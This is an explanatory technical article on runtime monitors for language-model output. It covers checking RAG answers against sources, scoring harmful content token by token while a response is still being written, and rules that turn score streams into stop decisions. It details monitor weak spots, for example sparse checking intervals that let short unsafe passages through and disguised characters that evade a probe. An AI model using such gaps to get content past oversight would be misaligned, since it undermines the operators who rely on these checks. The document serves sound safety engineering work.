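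## How can text be checked against source documents as it is written?

When an organisation gives a model documents or database results to answer from, a monitor can compare the answer with them. This is easier than judging whether a statement is true of the world, because the evidence is available. Even so, most tools check only the finished answer. Checking each token before it is added to the answer works well for numbers, where a simple rule is enough, but is less reliable for other content.

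Monitors usually check text against sources in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly by those passages, excluding outside knowledge and what the model learned in training. Many monitors test whether a source entails a claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. "The bridge opened in May 1932" entails "the bridge opened in the 1930s", contradicts "the bridge opened in 1950" and is neutral about what the bridge cost.

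### The RAGTruth dataset

Most of the detectors below use *RAGTruth* for training, testing or both. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it by giving 2,965 inputs to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages, described restaurants and nightlife venues using structured data and customer reviews, and summarized news articles.

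Two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans in each of the 17,790 responses, and responses on which they differed considerably had a third review. They marked 14,289 spans, and 43% of the responses contained at least one. The share was 29% for answers to questions and 69% for business descriptions, partly because the models often mishandled structured data.

Each span has one of four labels, depending on whether it conflicts with the source or adds unsupported information, and whether the problem is evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the source recommends a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The response gives weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. A true statement that isn't in the source also counts as a hallucination, but Niu and colleagues give it an extra tag so that users of the dataset can treat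 it differently.

Locating unsupported text is harder, for both people and software, than detecting that a response contains some. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of spans. A version of Llama 2 that Niu and colleagues trained on the dataset had an F1 of 79 for whole responses and 53 for spans. GPT-4 Turbo, given only a written instruction, had F1 scores of 63 and 28, and fewer than a fifth of the characters it flagged were unsupported.

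### HaluGate, step by step

HaluGate, described in vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, first uses a small classifier to decide from the user's request alone whether the answer needs checking. "When was Einstein born?" needs a check, but a request for a poem about autumn does not. The classifier takes about 12 milliseconds and was right on 96.4% of validation examples. If a question is factual but no tool results are available, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified.

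When there is source material, a second classifier reads the source, the question and the answer together and scores each token of the answer. Tokens that score above a threshold, 0.8 by default, count as unsupported, and the software joins neighbouring ones into spans. In vLLM's Eiffel Tower example, the classifier flags the year 1950 and a height of 500 metres, where the database record gives the height as 330 metres.

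On its own, this classifier has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the unsupported content, and about a third of its flags are wrong. HaluGate therefore passes each flagged span to an entailment model, which compares it with the source. If the source entails the span, HaluGate drops the flag. A span that contradicts the source, such as "1950", gets a severity of 4, and a neutral span gets 2. For example, a claim that workers repaint the tower every seven years would be neutral, because the record does not mention paint. vLLM tried using a single model with five labels for the whole task, but its F1 was only 21.7%.

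The entailment model can remove flags but can't add any, so it can't catch what the classifier missed. By vLLM's figures, even an entailment model that removed every false flag and kept every correct one would raise the F1 only to about 69%.

HaluGate does all this checking after generation. vLLM places the first classifier at request time and the other two models at response time, and *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a paper on the larger system, gives the same order. The project's documentation page, *Hallucination*, also describes extra scrutiny after the model answers. The token classifier is a bidirectional encoder, so its score for each word depends on the words after it as well as those before. This design doesn't support the label "during generation", which a table in a preview version of the vLLM Semantic Router documentation gives the tool.

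The operator decides what happens to a flagged answer. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection*, the check is off by default. An operator who turns it on can block the answer, put a warning in its text, add a warning to the header sent with it, or only write to a log. Proof that HaluGate was running therefore doesn't show that it stopped anything. An answer may also lack a warning because the first classifier judged the request non-factual and the comparison was skipped.

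Long sources slow the check. vLLM reports that it takes about 125 milliseconds for a 4,000-token source and 365 for a 16,000-token one. Truncating the source would save time, but *Fast and Faithful* (2026) warns that this can silently remove the evidence. The monitor may then raise a false alarm about a claim that the missing text supported, or report a claim as merely unsupported when the missing text contradicted it.

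### Why half-finished text is harder

A monitor has to judge unfinished sentences to stop unsupported claims before they appear. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) defines a prefix, the text up to a given point, as supported if some sensible continuation would produce a text that the source entails. For example, if the source says that profits rose in 2021 and fell in 2022, "Profits rose in" is supported because "2021" could follow, but "Profits rose in 2022" is unsupported whatever comes next.

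A detector trained only on finished text can do poorly on text that is still being written. Harary and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter entailment model on complete texts, and its F1 on prefixes from RAGTruth was 27.5. Further training on prefixes raised this to 47.6. For prefixes that covered less than a third of a sentence, the F1 rose from 4.9 to 27.0. The extra training also helped on complete sentences, so some of the gain probably came from seeing more examples of any kind. The model still did worst on the shortest prefixes, which contain the least information about how the sentence will continue.

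Training labels can also mark words as wrong too early. RAGTruth's annotators saw the whole answer, so they might mark "rose in 2022" as a single span. A detector trained on this label token by token learns to treat "rose" as wrong, although the sentence could still have ended correctly. Harary and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out prefixes that end inside a marked span.

They then used their detector to steer other models. At each step, the detector estimates the probability p that the source supports the text so far plus a candidate token. If p is below 0.5, the software lowers the candidate's logit ℓ, the raw number from which the model computes the token's probability:

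ℓ → ℓ + λ log(p / (1 − p))

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, the token's logit falls by about 2.2, which cuts its probability relative to unpenalized candidates to a ninth of what it was.

On a set of news articles, this raised the share of supported sentences in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries from 76% to 82%. It also increased the time per summary from 3.1 to 5.4 seconds. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 81.5% without steering. These percentages come from a separate entailment model, and an evaluation with GPT-4.1 also showed an improvement. The method needs the model's logits, so an outside operator can't use it on a closed model that doesn't reveal them.

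### Checking tokens inside the generation loop

LettucePrevent also intervenes before the model chooses the next token. It checks the most likely candidates against the source and lowers the logits of those it classifies as unsupported, which makes the model less likely to choose them. To save time, it skips the check when the top candidate's probability exceeds a set limit, so it misses any error that the model makes with high confidence.

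The operator can use a rule or a trained detector. The rule checks only numbers, rejecting any digit string that does not appear in the source. The detector, which has 68 million parameters, checks factual claims in general. It reads only from left to right, so its score for a token cannot depend on later words. This also allows a single pass over a finished answer to train it on every prefix.

*LettucePrevent* reports tests of the rule on 942 summary prompts and of the trained detector on 450 prompts, all from RAGTruth:

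| Model | Digit errors, without and with the rule | Added time | Unsupported spans, without and with the trained detector | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 → 23 | 5% | 1,808 → 1,741 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 → 22 | 9% | 2,232 → 2,269 | 144% |
| Llama 2 7B | 71 → 25 | 6% | 2,837 → 2,082 | 742% |

The rule cut errors in numbers written as digits by 65% to 86%, and the article bases its headline figure of over 60% on this result. The rule doesn't check numbers written as words, which some models also produced. *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Beccard, 2026), the thesis behind the article, reports a reduction of 52% to 65% across all forms of number.

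The rule takes little compute because it ignores meaning. It would allow the wrong answer in RAGTruth's ultrasound example, since both 20 and 32 appear in the source. It would also block a correct percentage that the model calculated from two figures in the source. The rule is therefore suitable for tasks where the model copies figures from documents, but not for those where it has to calculate with them.

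The trained detector made a statistically significant difference only on Llama 2, where it cut unsupported spans by 26.6%. It also added an average of 72 seconds per answer. The changes on Qwen and Mistral could easily be due to chance. In a separate test of detectors on unfinished text, its F1 was 0.39, which is described as weak in the article itself. This was slightly better than the 0.36 of LettuceDetect, a bidirectional detector built for finished text.

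*LettucePrevent* attributes the difference between models to tokenization, the way each model divides text into tokens. Beccard trained the detector on text tokenized with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, and the article treats Llama 2 as the only matching model. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the match is at best partial, because Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has about 128,000. The settings could also explain the difference, since the detector ran at every step on Llama 2 but skipped most high-confidence steps on the other two models. Harary and colleagues improved summaries by OLMo models even though their detector uses a different tokenizer, but that detector is about fifteen times larger than Beccard's. Running Beccard's detector at every step on all three models would help separate these explanations.

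This experiment used LettuceDetect rather than a person to count unsupported spans. Both LettuceDetect and the detector under test were trained on RAGTruth, so they may miss the same errors. LettuceDetect also rated Llama 2 as more prone to unsupported content than Mistral, while RAGTruth's human annotators found the reverse.

### Grounding Probes

A monitor that can wait for the complete answer can do considerably better. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give the source, question and finished response to a second model, the observer, which generates no text. They average the observer's hidden states over the response at a layer near the middle, and a linear probe uses this average to estimate the probability that the response contains unsupported content. Like TokenHD, the method works on answers from closed models.

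With a 14-billion-parameter observer, the probe had an AUC of 0.894 on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses and took about 200 milliseconds per response. Across four observers, asking the observer directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave an AUC at least 0.166 lower than the probe's.

The probe gives one score per response, while LettuceDetect scores each token. Rathmayr and colleagues combine the two by taking 45% of LettuceDetect's highest token score and 55% of the probe's score. The combined score had an AUC of 0.858 to 0.934 across the six models that wrote the responses:

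| Model that wrote the responses | Responses with unsupported content | AUC, probe alone | AUC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Average of the six | 34.9% | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All responses pooled | 34.9% | 0.894 | 0.924 |

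The pooled AUC of 0.924 is higher than the average of 0.896 because pooling adds comparisons between models. Many of the pooled pairs consist of a bad response from Mistral and a good one from GPT-4. A detector can rank these pairs correctly just by giving Mistral's responses higher scores in general.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that model A writes 100 responses, of which 10 are bad, and model B writes 100, of which 50 are bad. A detector rates every response from B as more likely to be bad than every response from A, but ranks each model's own responses at random. Its AUC for either model alone is 0.5, no better than chance. Pooling the responses gives 60 bad and 140 good ones, or 8,400 pairs of one bad and one good response. The detector correctly ranks all 4,500 pairs of a bad B and a good A, none of the 500 pairs of a bad A and a good B, and half of the remaining 3,400. Its pooled AUC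 is therefore 6,200 out of 8,400, or 0.74, although it can't tell a good response from a bad one by the same model.

A company that uses a single model should therefore look at the figure for that model, or for one with a similar error rate. The choice of threshold matters even more. At the default threshold of 0.5, the combined score has a pooled F1 of 0.82, but an F1 of only 0.56 to 0.58 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where only about one response in ten is bad.

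*CORTEX* (2026) looks for individual unsupported tokens by comparing a model's hidden states with and without the retrieved documents, which should influence supported tokens more. This comparison alone would wrongly flag some supported tokens, such as the end of a name when its first letters already make it nearly certain. CORTEX therefore also accounts for the documents' indirect influence on a token through the words before it.

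### A faithful summary of a wrong document

All of these tools treat the source as correct. Suppose a clinic's memo tells staff to store a vaccine between 2 and 15 °C, but the upper limit is a typing error for 8 °C. A model summarizes the memo:

"Store the vaccine between 2 and 15 °C."

HaluGate's token classifier should flag nothing, which leaves no flagged text for the entailment model to check. LettucePrevent's number rule allows "15" because the memo contains it. A Grounding Probe should give the summary a low score, perhaps 0.05. The memo does support the summary, so each result is correct on that point, but the summary is false, and staff who follow it could spoil the vaccine.

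Suppose the model learned the correct range in training and is about to write "8". The number rule would lower the probability of that token, making the false "15" more likely. If the model wrote "8" anyway, HaluGate should report a contradiction at its highest severity. A more accurate source monitor would not help, because it would pass the false summary and flag the true one more consistently. To claim that its summaries are true, the clinic would need separate evidence that its memos were correct when the model read them.

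## How can harmful content be scored before a response is finished?

A monitor for harmful content learns from examples that people or other models have labelled under a written policy, because it has no source document to check against. Nearly all of those labels apply to finished responses. A monitor that runs while the model writes has to score a prefix, the part written so far, which may be harmless even if the full response turns out to be harmful. Its developers must therefore decide how to label prefixes. Some label individual tokens, some use only the label of the whole response, and others label a prefix by what tends to follow it. A score of 0.8 therefore means something different from one monitor to another. On public test sets, the best of these monitors come within two or three F1 points of monitors that read finished text.

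### Why the label of the whole response is not enough

Suppose a response begins "To get into your neighbour's email account, start by". It could continue with "asking her for the password" or "sending her a fake login page". A reader can label the finished response as harmful or harmless, but that label doesn't show how a monitor should have scored the first nine words.

The simplest solution is to give every prefix the label of the finished response. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that this marks openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever the response later turns harmful. Another option is to run a guard model (a safety classifier such as Llama Guard 3) on each prefix as if it were a complete response. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on finished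 responses. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for harmful and benign responses, was 92.8 on finished text but 78.6 on growing prefixes. On prefixes, the model still caught 98% of the harmful responses, but it wrongly flagged 37% of the benign ones, compared with 7% when it read them whole.

A monitor that scores every token as the response is written has many chances to stop a harmless response by mistake. If a single flag stops the response, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000 at random, it will stop 39% of harmless 500-token responses. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but the monitor still needs a much lower error rate per token than a monitor that scores only the finished response needs per response.

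### FineHarm and the Streaming Content Monitor

To train a monitor on partial text, Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. A language model labels each sentence, and every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence counts as harmful, while function words such as "to" and "the" do not. The researchers had first tried comparing the token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored version, and then prompting a strong language model to mark the harmful words, but neither method gave reasonable labels.

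If the email response turned out to be harmful, this rule would mark "get", "neighbour's", "email", "account" and "start", although none of these words is harmful by itself. The labels show which sentence was harmful but very little about which words made it harmful. Li, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss nuances of meaning and context.

Their Streaming Content Monitor is a Qwen2.5 model with two added outputs. One scores each token. The other scores the whole response from its last token, and the developers remove it after training. The training error covers both outputs and adds a term that links them:

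L = −log(1 − r + r × m)

Here r is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score. If r is 0.9 and m is only 0.2, the term is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the term falls to 0.09. The monitor therefore learns not to call a response harmful without flagging at least one of its tokens. In the opposite case, with r at 0.1 and m at 0.9, the term is only 0.01, so training on the ordinary token labels has to discourage false alarms in benign responses. Removing the term lowered the macro F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 97.9 to 92.5, and that of the 7-billion version from 97.5 to 96.1.

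In use, a program stops the response once the monitor has flagged k tokens. Raising k increases precision on harmful responses from about 84% to 98% but lowers recall from 99% to 91%. With k tuned on separate data, all three sizes of the monitor had a macro F1 above 95. The monitor detected harmful responses after an average of 18% of their tokens, or about 75 words of a typical harmful response in FineHarm, which has about 416 words.

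All these figures come from FineHarm's test portion, which is probably easier than live traffic. The monitor reads the prompt as well as the response, and almost 99% of the harmful responses answer a harmful prompt, while 63% of the benign ones answer a harmless prompt. Based on the dataset's counts, a rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, without reading the response, would have a macro F1 of about 78. About 41% of the harmful responses that Li, Sheng and colleagues collected came from an uncensored model, while all the benign ones came from an existing dataset. A monitor could therefore also do well partly by recognizing that model's style, and only a test on other data would show how much this contributes.

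### Qwen3Guard-Stream and the first unsafe token

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds of guard model. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads finished text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as it arrives. Qwen3Guard-Stream needs only the text, so it can monitor closed models.

Qwen3Guard-Stream adds two small classifiers to the final layer of a Qwen3 model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. One scores the user's prompt and the other scores each token of the response. Both give probabilities for three levels (safe, controversial and unsafe) and for categories of harm such as violence or self-harm.

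The Qwen Team labeled tokens by finding the point where each harmful response first becomes unsafe. Several language models wrote continuations of every prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the completed responses. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of its completions were unsafe or controversial, a cutoff the team found agreed well with human labels. Because language models sometimes continue an innocent prefix in a harmful way, a larger Qwen model then judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next. The boundary is the first token whose prefix meets both conditions. Every earlier token counts as safe, and the boundary token and everything after it receive the label of the whole response.

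If 90% of the continuations of the email prefix described a break-in, the prefix would meet the first condition. But the judge should find nothing unsafe in the prefix itself, so the boundary would come later, perhaps at "fake login page".

The "controversial" label records disagreement between models rather than people. The Qwen Team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and an item became controversial if the two models disagreed about it. An operator can treat this level as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The choice affects scores because test sets follow different policies. On prompts from a moderation dataset released by OpenAI, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version had an F1 of 80 in loose mode and 74 in strict mode. On Aegis, another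 set of prompts, it had 76 in loose mode and 86 in strict mode.

Scoring partial text is somewhat less accurate than scoring finished text. Across seven sets of English responses, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads finished text. These averages use whichever mode did better on each set, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which mode would do better on new traffic. Accuracy also varied widely between sets, with the streaming version's F1 at 88.9 on one and 64.6 on another.

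Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once, which takes much less computation than repeatedly running a guard designed for finished text. If such a guard checks everything written so far after every 32 tokens of a 1,024-token response, it processes 16,896 tokens in total, unless it can reuse earlier work.

The Qwen Team also tested whether the monitor flags harm at the right moment. Annotators marked the sentence in which each of 813 responses first became unsafe or controversial, and the team discarded responses with inconsistent annotations. The monitor's first flag fell in the marked sentence in nearly 86% of cases. But Kavumba and colleagues, who reused these responses, note that the marked sentence is the first sentence in 91% of them, so a program that flagged the opening words of every response would score higher. The test shows that the monitor reacts early to responses that are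 harmful from the start, but it includes few responses in which harm appears later.

### Kelp and its rule about time

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs no token labels. It learns from whole-response labels and the assumption that a harmful response starts out benign, becomes harmful and stays harmful.

During training, the first ten tokens of every response are labeled benign, and the last ten take the label of the whole response. For the tokens in between, one penalty applies when the harm score changes from one token to the next, and another applies when it falls. For a harmful response, the score should ideally start low, rise once and stay high. The labels don't mark where the score should rise, so the monitor must learn this from many harmful and benign responses.

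The assumption suits a system that stops at the first alarm, since nobody will see what would have followed. But training pushes a response's first ten tokens towards a low score even if the response is harmful from the first sentence, as most were in the Qwen Team's timing test. Training also pushes the score to stay high when harmless advice follows a harmful passage. Kelp's score is therefore a poor guide to whether the current sentence is harmful.

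Kelp reads the hidden states of the model that is writing and keeps a running memory of the risk so far. At each token, it computes a candidate value and a weight z between 0 and 1, then mixes the candidate into the memory:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

The memory is a list of numbers, but a single number shows the effect. If the old value is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.9, a weight of 0.8 gives 0.76, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.27. Strong evidence can therefore change the memory at once, while weak evidence has to accumulate. Kelp then extrapolates the change slightly, which Li, Wu and colleagues describe as a way to anticipate rising risk. But in use, the extrapolation adds only 1/2048 of the latest change, which would turn 0.76 into 0.7603, so it can hardly affect when an alarm comes.

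The time constraint matters much more. When Qwen3-8B answered prompts from the safety dataset WildGuard, Kelp's streaming F1, which counts a single flagged token anywhere as an alarm, was 0.83 with the constraint and 0.51 without it. The F1 based on the final token alone barely changed (0.85 with the constraint, 0.84 without). A monitor can therefore judge finished responses well but perform poorly while the model is still writing. On these prompts, the constraint didn't help a simpler probe that lacked the memory, so the two parts worked only in combination.

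Kelp's streaming F1 was 0.92 on prompts from another dataset, S-Eval. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token. In a test on WildGuard prompts, replacing every flagged response with a refusal reduced the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%, with little change in general helpfulness.

Most of these results come from StreamGuardBench, a benchmark built by Li, Wu and colleagues. It contains 268,000 labelled pairs of prompts and responses, written by the same ten models that the monitor is meant to watch, which makes the test more realistic than one using old text from other models. But Kimi-K2, another language model, supplied most of the labels, and Kelp trained on data from the same sources as the test. The benchmark therefore favours Kelp over general guard models such as Llama Guard 3, which had a streaming F1 of 0.56 on the WildGuard prompts.

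### StreamGuard and harm to come

Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast how harmful the finished response is likely to be. The target for each prefix is an expected value:

V(x, y) = E[O(x, y + continuation)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the text so far, and O is a judge's harm score for the completed response, from 0 to 1. E is the average over plausible continuations. To estimate this average, Kavumba and colleagues sample 16 continuations, four each from two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and score the completed responses with a Qwen3Guard model. If 12 completions of the email prefix score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. The Qwen Team's method would label the same prefix safe. Copying the final label back to the prefix would give 0 or 1, depending on how this particular response continued.

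The sampling happens only when the developers prepare the training data. In use, StreamGuard reads the text once and gives each prefix a score. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision across the monitors they timed. They compared the 8-billion-parameter version with Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size in strict mode:

| Measure | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
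| Average F1 on six sets of responses | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Alarm on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Alarm late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| No alarm | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False positive rate on harmless responses that look unsafe | 4.5% | 4.6% |

The three timing rows use the Qwen Team's 813 responses, of which StreamGuard missed about 40 and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. An alarm is "on time" if it comes before the end of the marked sentence. Because every response in this set is unsafe, a program that raised an alarm at the first word of every response would always be on time. The false positive rates offer some reassurance, because StreamGuard flagged no more harmless responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream did. Those harmless responses use vocabulary similar to that of unsafe requests.

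The evidence that forecasting works better is modest. StreamGuard's 3-billion-parameter version and Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4-billion version have the same average F1, 81.0. StreamGuard leads at 8 billion partly because Qwen3Guard-Stream does worse at that size than at 4 billion. StreamGuard was also trained on the training portions of three of the six test sets, although its largest gain was on one of the other three. Since a Qwen3Guard model scored the continuations, StreamGuard probably shares some of Qwen3Guard-Stream's errors in classifying harmful content.

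A forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only the smaller Llama 3 model, 93.8% of alarms were on time, compared with 85.9% when they used only the smaller Qwen2.5 model. Scoring a prefix by its most harmful continuation instead of the average raised the share of on-time alarms to 95.1%, but also raised the false positive rate from 4.5% to 6.8%. A StreamGuard score of 0.75 is therefore an estimate for a particular group of models. A deployed model that usually refuses harmful requests might continue the same prefix harmlessly far more often.

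*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) double-checks alarms from a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When this monitor flags a token, a second copy with extra training briefly predicts the rest of the response, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. The program stops the response only if both models judge it unsafe. The second check is needed because alarms can be premature. In the paper's tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28.4% of sensitive but harmless exchanges at its smallest size and 11.4% at its largest.

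### Probes on the generator's hidden states

StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream both require a second language model. Kelp instead reads the hidden states of the model writing the response, and a simpler probe can do the same. Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, trained a small network on the hidden states from one middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The network scores each token from that token's hidden state and keeps no separate memory, though the hidden state already reflects the preceding text.

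The training labels come from Qwen3Guard-Gen and apply to whole responses. To decide which tokens should carry the label, Li and Xue weight each token's training error by the probe's own current score:

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

where zₜ is the raw score of token t. For three tokens with raw scores of 0, 0 and 3, the weights are about 4.5%, 4.5% and 91%, so the token that already looks most unsafe determines most of the update. The span-max loss of Obeso and colleagues works in a similar way inside a fabricated name or date. Here, though, the span is the whole response. The probe may learn to react to words that are merely common in harmful responses, because no label tells it which words did the harm.

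On responses from Li and Xue's own Chinese dataset, the probe had an F1 of 0.94. That figure measures agreement with Qwen3Guard-Gen, which labelled the data, and says nothing about cases in which the guard is wrong. For a fairer test, Li and Xue took 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with human labels, half of them unsafe. They also measured what each monitor adds to the cost of running the generator:

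| Monitor | F1 against human labels | Added memory | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 0.50 | 8 MB | About 0.1 ms |
| Probe, adjusted threshold | 0.795 | 8 MB | About 0.1 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | About 0.85 | 14–16 GB | 40–54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion parameters | About 0.85 | 14–16 GB | 450–600 ms |

At its default threshold, the probe had a recall of 35% and a precision of 93%. It caught about 175 of the 500 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13 of the safe ones. With the threshold that gave the best F1 on this task, it caught about 395 but wrongly flagged about 99. An operator needs labelled examples of similar traffic to find such a threshold. Li and Xue accept that the probe is the weaker classifier and think it is best used as a low-compute first screen, with a full guard model checking whatever it flags.

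In the comparison, Qwen3Guard-Stream had an F1 of about 0.85, close to the 0.859 that the Qwen Team reports for BeaverTails, which also gives some outside support to the team's result.

Li and Xue then ran the probe while the model was writing. On their Chinese data, it interrupted about 92% of unsafe responses within the first 20% of their tokens. Most of the remaining unsafe responses disguised forbidden words with similar-sounding or similar-looking characters. The probe's F1 score was 0.90 on the Chinese data, 0.75 on BeaverTails and 0.79 on a set of Chinese adversarial prompts. These figures are probably optimistic, because they again measure agreement with Qwen3Guard-Gen, and because Li and Xue chose the best of about 20,000 combinations of settings by replaying the same recorded scores.

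Scoring every second token halved the number of checks and changed F1 by less than one point. Checking only every 100 tokens lowered recall to between 19% and 27%, because unsafe passages in these responses were often only 10 to 100 tokens long and could fall between checks.

### What a high score means

The training targets determine what each monitor's score can reasonably mean:

| Monitor | Training target for partial text | What a high score suggests | Source of the main results |
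|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Unsafe from the first token at which a judge finds harm and most continuations are harmful | Harm is already present | Public test sets, plus its developers' own timing test |
| StreamGuard | Average harm of 16 sampled completions | Harm is likely to follow | Public test sets and the Qwen Team's timing test |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Harmful for the content words of harmful sentences | The text resembles sentences from harmful responses | Its developers' own dataset |
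| Kelp | Benign at the start, the response's label at the end | The text resembles the later part of a harmful response | Its developers' own benchmark |
| Li and Xue's probe | The response's label, mainly on the highest-scoring tokens | The hidden state resembles those in responses that a guard model flagged | Its developers' own dataset, plus human-labelled BeaverTails |

Two monitors can therefore give the same prefix different scores and both be correct. For "To get into your neighbour's email account, start by", Qwen3Guard-Stream should give a low score because the text contains nothing harmful yet, while StreamGuard should give a high score if most continuations would be harmful.

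The difference also affects how a reviewer can check an alarm. If the score means that harm is already present, the reviewer can read the text up to the alarm and agree or disagree. If it means that harm is likely to follow, that text may be harmless, and the alarm stopped the model from writing the rest. The reviewer would have to let the deployed model continue from the same point many times and count how often the result was harmful. A resemblance score is even harder to check at a particular token, because its training target did not mark where the harm began. The reviewer can check only whether flagged responses usually turn out to be harmful when the model finishes them.

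## How does a stream of scores become a decision to stop, flag or release?

A monitor may score a 500-token response 500 times, but the program that receives the scores can only release the text, flag it, stop the response or pass it to a stronger check, so it needs a rule for turning many scores into one decision. Acting on any single high score catches bad text early but also interrupts many good responses, because each score is another chance of a false alarm. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms, but the user may read bad text before the program acts.

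### Combining token scores

The simplest rule raises an alarm as soon as any token scores above the threshold, which amounts to tracking the maximum score so far. Another rule waits for several high scores in a row. A program can also compare the threshold with a running average, often an exponential moving average:

Aₜ = (1 − α) × Aₜ₋₁ + α × sₜ

Here sₜ is the newest token's score, Aₜ is the updated average, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the newest score counts. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, α is 0.2 and ordinary tokens score 0.1:

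| Rule | One stray token scores 0.95 | A harmful passage begins and every token scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any token above 0.5 | False alarm | Alarm at the first token |
| Three in a row above 0.5 | No alarm | Alarm at the third token |
| Running average above 0.5 | No alarm (the average peaks at 0.27) | Alarm at the fourth token |

A delay of two or three tokens hardly matters if the harmful passage runs for a paragraph, but it is too long for a fabricated surname of two tokens. The three-in-a-row rule could never detect that surname, and the running average would reach only 0.39. Averages therefore suit harmful passages better than invented names and dates, where most of the evidence may come from a single token.

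Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the scores of a probe that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, they average the raw scores over 16 tokens so that one stray high score can't get a whole response flagged. In use, they switch to an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. They also weight the training error towards the highest-scoring tokens, much as Li and Xue do. Averaging and weighting each reduced the amount of harmful material that got past the probe, and the two together worked best.

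Requiring several flags in a row before stopping a response can greatly reduce false stops. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens, and its errors are independent, a rule that stops at the first flag will stop 99% of harmless 500-token responses. Requiring two flags in a row cuts that to about 5%, and requiring three cuts it to about 0.05%. The real benefit is smaller because errors cluster. A chemical term that is wrongly flagged often spans several tokens, and the tokens around it may score high too.

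The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response after flagging k tokens, which don't have to be consecutive. It can detect harm scattered through a response, but false flags also add up, so it is more likely to stop a long harmless response than a short one.

### The repeated-testing problem

Suppose a response contains 40 names, dates and other entities, all correct, and a monitor wrongly flags 10% of correct entities. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, so 98.5% of such responses would raise at least one false alarm. A 10% false positive rate is realistic, since Obeso and colleagues measured their probes' recall at that rate.

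To hold the share of correct responses with an alarm to 5%, the false positive rate f for each entity has to satisfy

1 − (1 − f)⁴⁰ = 0.05

This gives f ≈ 0.13%, nearly 80 times lower than 10%. A threshold that strict also catches fewer fabrications, so nobody should expect the 72% recall of Obeso and colleagues' best probe on long answers to survive the change. The right threshold also depends on the length of the response:

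| Correct entities in the response | Responses with an alarm at 10% per entity | At 1% | At 0.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 33% | 5% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 12% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If an obscure but correct name gets a high score once, it will probably get one each time it appears. Suppose the 40 entities form eight groups of five, and the monitor flags either every entity in a group or none. If each entity has a 10% chance of being flagged, 57% of correct responses raise an alarm. If all 40 entities form one group, only 10% do. The average is four false flags per response in every case, so clustering puts the same number of flags in fewer responses.

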